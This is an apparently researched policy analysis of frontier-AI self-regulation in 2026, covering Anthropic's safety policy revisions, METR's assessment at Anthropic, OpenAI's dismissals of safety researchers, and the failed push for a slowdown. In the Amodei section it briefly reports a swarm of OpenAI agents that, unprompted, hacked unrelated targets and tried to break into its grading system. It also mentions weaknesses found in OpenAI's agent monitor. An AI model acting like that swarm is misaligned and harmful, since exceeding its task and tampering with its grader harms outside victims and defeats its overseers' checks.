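Not every revision weakened the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. To use its exception, OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, on balance favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse.

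Conditional promises could work in theory. If two developers each promise to match the other's safeguards, both can be strict without falling behind. But they would also keep their promises if neither were strict. The outcome depends on what each can prove to the other, and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors requires strong evidence about all of them. Developers keep much of that evidence secret, often especially from one another.

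### How many promises companies have kept

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight commitments made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

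A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because the researchers could count only what it had disclosed. It might also have good reason to keep details of its security from thieves. But if a company discloses nothing, the public can't tell whether it has strong security or none, which makes the commitment nearly useless as a reassurance.

The pledge companies made in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check, since it included publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Four more companies joined the original 16. By December 2025, METR's list of published frameworks covered 12 of the 20 companies. Z.ai and Mistral were among the eight missing. xAI had only a draft in time for Paris, then missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version and published it in August.

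The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants much stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade in December 2025, a C+. The grades reflect whether the experts think a company does enough, so a developer with modest promises could keep them all and still get a D.

A count of documents would miss some of the promises that developers have failed to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. In May 2024, just after OpenAI dissolved the team doing this research, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to that amount.

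Anthropic has reported some failures itself. In October 2024 it listed four shortfalls from the first year of its policy, according to its public record (Anthropic 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the danger minimal in every case, and the new version of the policy removed or clarified several of the rules it had missed. A more serious failure came out in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, notes an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but an outside inspector might have found it much sooner.

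### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside check of a safety threshold so far concerns automated research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI.

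*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. OpenAI reportedly broke a promise about how it would divide its own compute.

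Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On their main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

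Estimating how much of this speedup was due to AI took more judgment. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the computers to run it.

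Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where a redaction mattered.

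Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. This is a good safety reason for the redactions as well as a commercial one, since the threshold is meant to flag the danger of faster AI research everywhere. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR also used the private evidence to test a public claim by Anthropic. The company wrote in its August risk report that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

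METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, and it thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

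"Less than a factor of two" was therefore probably true but still gave readers the wrong impression. California forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would have trouble winning a case over the difference between 1.97 and two. METR published its review correcting the impression 113 days after July 15, which is about how long AI time horizons take to double at the latest rate.

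### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic changed its public position within two weeks. It was preparing to sell shares and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
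| November 2 | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face large lawsuits, so general securities law may have done more than the safety framework to encourage candor here. METR's November 5 report or new internal data could also explain the change.

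The declaration counts in Anthropic's favor in one respect, because a company determined to avoid its own rules could have stopped at the previous day's assessment. Anthropic had written then that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The threshold can also be met on the basis of progress the company expects, so Anthropic did not have to wait for a finished model that met it.

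Very little followed automatically, however. Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic would normally have needed matching safeguards before it trained or deployed a model with a comparable ability. Under the current policy, the threshold calls for work Anthropic had already planned, such as keeping central logs of important AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior. Probably neither of Anthropic's two promises to delay applies. One applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and in June Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos within six to 12 months. The other applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, which is hard to get while developers keep so much secret.

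The policy also requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, but only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model covered by the report has crossed the threshold. The November declaration was about expected models, so this requirement may not have taken effect yet.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are an important check on developers when outsiders see so little. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

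The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI needs some rules about confidential information, and an employee can break them for good reasons. But whatever the facts are, an employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs after contact with an evaluator will probably be more careful about what she tells evaluators, even if she has permission to talk to them.

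California's whistleblower protection offers limited help because it covers only certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to a nonprofit such as METR. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns, but these are again the company's own promises.

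### The defense of self-regulation

Defenders of self-regulation argue first that companies can revise their rules faster than legislatures can. Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times since September 2023, including five times in less than five months of 2026. After the February 24 rewrite, readers pointed out that its definition of "doubling the rate of progress" was ambiguous, and the company corrected it on April 2.

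A company can remove a requirement just as fast. On July 8, a week before the date its August report covers, Anthropic narrowed the automated research threshold. The threshold would no longer count as crossed if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stayed steady. Anthropic argued that this need not lead to further acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect. Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a developer will change or ignore a threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless. The November declaration is some evidence against this prediction, though it was easier to make because it required no pause.

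Technical knowledge is a better argument for letting companies judge their own models, but it is still a weak one. It is a good reason to have company researchers supply the evidence, since even METR, which specializes in these measurements, needed eleven weeks of help from Anthropic's researchers. It is a weak reason to let the company decide what the evidence shows. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse, faults that outsiders noticed without secret knowledge of AI.

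Defenders of voluntary frameworks can also point out that lawmakers copied from them when writing SB 53. But Anthropic handles California's requirements in separate compliance documents, so the state may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the company's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. A law that punishes companies for ignoring their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, because a developer that has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause can't easily break that promise.

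### What outside verification would need

METR's work at Anthropic is a useful starting point because it shows which parts of verification a company will accept and which it won't.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | What a reliable check would need |
|---|---|---|
| What can the evaluator see? | Whatever Anthropic agrees to show | A legal right to records, staff and unreleased models |
| When does the check start? | When both sides agree | When most staff start using a new model |
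| Who decides what to redact? | Anthropic | Somebody without a commercial interest |
| Who sees the full evidence? | METR and some Anthropic staff | An authority that can act on it |
| What happens after a bad result? | Publication | A required response by a fixed date |

Checks should begin with internal use because a model can help build its successor long before the model reaches customers. The evaluator should also test safeguards instead of only reading about them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did this at OpenAI for three weeks and found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny. A complete check would include a second visit to verify them.

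Redactions are a problem mainly because METR can put pressure on a company only by publishing. Bank examiners read confidential records at large banks and keep most of what they find secret, but they can still order a bank to change its behavior. An AI inspector with similar powers would not have to choose between informing the public and keeping competitors from copying a research method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a quicker version, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

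Giving officials such power also has risks. More people would know the developers' secrets, and an administration could use an inspection to punish a company it disliked. Written criteria, deadlines and a right to appeal would reduce this danger. Separating the evaluators from the officials who can issue orders, as aviation does with accident investigation, would also help.

Reviewers' independence from the companies also matters. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. A legal right of access would remove that risk.

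Regular assessments would cost little. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating it every three months at five developers would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly 12 full-time evaluators. Testing the models and safeguards directly might require several times as many. Qualified evaluators are scarce and could earn far more at the companies they would inspect, but employing them would cost a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

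## When developers asked for a slower pace in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked frontier developers, including his own company, to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours, Axios reported the next day in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). These executives set the daily pace of AI, and they were asking governments to help them reduce it. Each of the five positions on pace and steering implies something about what should have happened next.

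### What Amodei asked for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently enough for safety researchers to learn much from them. One of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace now was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, hacked targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to break into the system that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At METR's latest doubling time, AI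 time horizons would grow roughly three- to tenfold in that period. That makes a much more capable swarm plausible, although the damage would also depend on how quickly defenders reacted.

He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators would report incidents, examine how the company trains models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this unilaterally and asked governments to require it of other developers. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

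There is a good technical case for the first step. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release, while the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal uses of AI. Apollo tests models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has a stake in this argument.

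### How long a slowdown could last

Amodei set a limit on his own proposal: democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Suppose US developers would reach some dangerous level of ability in T months, and Chinese developers would reach it L months after them. US developers could then work at

T / (T + L)

of their normal speed without arriving second. If T is 12 months and L is six, they could work at two-thirds speed and gain six months for safety research. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two." That would take a lead of a year or two, or a Chinese slowdown as well. His proposal therefore depends heavily on its third step, and on export controls, which lengthen the lead.

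The formula may be too strict. Chinese developers learn partly from US models, so if US developers slow down, Chinese developers may slow down too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei claimed more about the danger of a Chinese lead than he showed. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead is in, and why models should matter so much more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. If a small Chinese lead in AI models would not matter much, democracies have more time than the formula allows.

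The same reasoning applies to a single company. David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of the Trump administration's AI policy, told developers on September 13 that he would support a decision to slow down. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote. He had a point, at least about Anthropic. In June the company had expected other developers to match its Mythos model within six to 12 months. If it had a similar lead in September, it could have slowed down alone and delayed the next dangerous abilities by up to the length of that lead. After its rivals caught up, it would have lost customers by waiting longer, without slowing progress at the frontier. A developer already behind could not have slowed that progress at all by acting alone.

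Sacks's answer also doesn't cover a joint slowdown, for which the companies did need permission. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could pass an exemption, or the Justice Department could say in advance that it would not challenge a particular agreement.

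### The refusal

President Trump refused the request within days. He told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and he called the companies' concerns "a hoax" in a phone call to a conference where Nvidia's Jensen Huang was speaking. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. Garekar found that congressional leaders said something should be done but offered no firm plans, less than seven weeks before the midterm elections.

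Trump's and Sacks's objections do not fit together well, because strict rules could ruin the leading developers or entrench them but are unlikely to do both. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, while Sacks suspected regulatory capture at the expense of newer rivals.

Sacks also criticized the developers' motives, arguing that they were not acting purely out of altruism, since they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. But a company that slows down because it fears lawsuits over a real danger is responding to the law as it should.

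The White House did act on one part of Amodei's third step that same month, when it moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei later applauded the move. A hotline helps after something goes wrong but does not slow AI development.

### September 29

Trump invited technology executives to the White House on September 29. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

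Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing," ranging from internal controls that monitor what models can do, through internal and external review, to independent oversight by the board. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States was keeping its self-regulatory approach. The commitment, which Trump called "morally binding," is voluntary and carries no penalty. It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time.

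Amodei got the text to include outside evaluators but not a limit on the pace of development. Basu summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The list of signatories helps explain these terms, since it includes Nvidia, whose chief executive had dismissed the risks and whose sales depend on developers wanting more chips. Amodei called the document "a start," while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considered the document a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered.

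The Senate had a binding alternative in front of it that same day. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main terms:

| Subject | Duty under Warner's bill |
|---|---|
| New models | Give the board access at least 45 days before release |
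| Safety | Have a safety plan and meet the board's enforceable standards |
| Incidents | Report within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is in imminent danger |

The 45-day lead time would have changed what developers do. Anthropic made Mythos Preview widely available to its staff 42 days before it gave the first outside partners access. If that limited launch had counted as a release, Anthropic would have had to give the board the model three days before most of its staff got it.

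Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and a single objection is enough to stop such a request. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and preferred a role for "independent judges." He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws and warned against legislating hastily. His objection shows less than a lost vote would, because the bill did not yet have a number and senators often make these requests to put opponents on record. Cruz was also working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

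Cruz's preference for judges also appeared in Anthropic's confidential bill, which Politico published on October 16. The bill would have required the government to go to court before blocking a model. Anthropic may have written that clause to win over senators like Cruz, which would mean the senator influenced the company, or the idea may already have been going around.

House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." But Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called that day for mandatory testing of models before release. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wanted the Senate to return before the election if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise to take up the subject afterward. By early December,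 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, although the FRONTIER Act had been revised.

### What developers did next

Anthropic quickly kept its promise on evaluators. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On October 15, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff got desks, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive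 findings.

Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture as a whole probably doesn't depend on Anthropic, since $1 billion over five years would average about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But Faculty is much smaller and could come to depend on the work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

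METR's team started its assessment of Anthropic on August 12, so the September essay cannot have caused it, although METR published the assessment in November. METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since well before August, and in May it expected the company to amend a public report along the lines of an updated METR review. The September promise therefore expanded an existing arrangement. The assessment does support the first of Amodei's two reasons, the speedup. As Brinsa notes, Amodei had named the speedup eight weeks before METR published its estimate.

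OpenAI's conduct was less consistent with its chief executive's endorsement. On September 29 it launched products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. While Altman was speaking, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions," but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Ten days later it fired three safety researchers, one of whom said the dispute was about his contact with METR.

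Examples of a company delaying a model are harder to find. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in late October and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in November. On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but it did not announce a pause. A company could have held back a model without saying so, but customers saw little sign that the industry had slowed.

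In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps toward these principles and hoped to formalize them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

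### How the five positions fit

| Position | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Law keeps falling behind | AI keeps advancing and no binding rule follows | The result fits, but US leaders refused a rule rather than running out of time |
| The lag is overstated | Existing law deals with much of the danger | Partly, because liability and securities law put pressure on companies but did not set a pace |
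| Adaptive governance can keep up | A standing body turns the warning into a new duty | Hardly tested, because the United States had no such body |
| Companies steer more | The leading developers get what they agree on | Poorly for joint limits, well for what each company decided alone |
| Governments steer more | Developers cannot coordinate without official help | Well for joint limits, poorly for the pace of development |

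This episode supports the pacing argument less than its outcome suggests. Warner had a bill ready 17 days after the essay, so drafting was not the obstacle. A Congress that wanted the rule might still have been too slow, since the new board would have needed staff and standards, but the episode did not test that. Existing antitrust rules, written long before AI, even made a joint slowdown legally risky.

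Supporters of adaptive governance could point to the six METR staff at Anthropic, who had access within five weeks. This shows that outside oversight can start quickly when a company wants it. But adaptive governance also requires officials who can start oversight quickly at a company that doesn't want it.

Developers asked for limits and a president turned them down, a reversal of the roles expected of each side. The president prevailed, but refusing to act is the easiest thing for a government to do. Slowing down a developer that wants to go faster is a much harder test of a government's power, and the June order against Anthropic is better evidence of that power. The episode counts against the technopolar thesis in one respect, because the leaders of several of the world's most powerful companies publicly agreed on what they wanted from Washington and did not get it. But the refusal also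 meant that the companies still decided what to train and when to release it.

### Concern and strategy

Amodei's essay could reflect concern about AI or commercial calculation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. But a call for caution could also hurt a company looking for investors, so the timing doesn't establish the motive. The endorsements are even weaker evidence of concern, because Trump had long opposed strict AI rules and a rival could support a slowdown with little risk of having to carry it out.

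Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a developer is sincere. A new act changes the odds by the ratio

P(act if sincere) / P(act if strategic)

If a sincere developer has an 80% chance of publishing such an essay and a strategic one has a 60% chance, the observer should become 57% confident that the developer is sincere. Holding back a finished, profitable model for months while rivals continue would be stronger evidence. If a sincere developer would do this 30% of the time and a strategic one 3%, the same observer should become about 91% confident. These percentages are invented, but an act that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of sincerity.

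A company may also have mixed motives, fearing a catastrophe while seeing that rules to prevent it would help its business. Karpf mainly asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A chief executive's sincerity does not settle that question, because her successor may think differently.

The kind of limit a leading developer supports would help show whether it is acting out of self-interest. If every company has to work at half speed, a rival that was six months behind needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader's head start doubles in time. A ceiling on capability shortens that head start, because the leader has to wait at the ceiling while others catch up. Amodei's "speed limits" sound more like a uniform slowdown than a ceiling, though that would depend on the details of a bill. If Anthropic supported a ceiling that stopped its own best model first, self-interest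 would be a much poorer explanation.

Developers will face another test when evaluators find something embarrassing. If METR concludes that Anthropic should delay a release, Anthropic will have to decide whether to wait and whether to let METR publish its reasons in full. Altman, Musk and Hassabis face an earlier test, which is whether to accept embedded evaluators. They can do so without anyone's permission.
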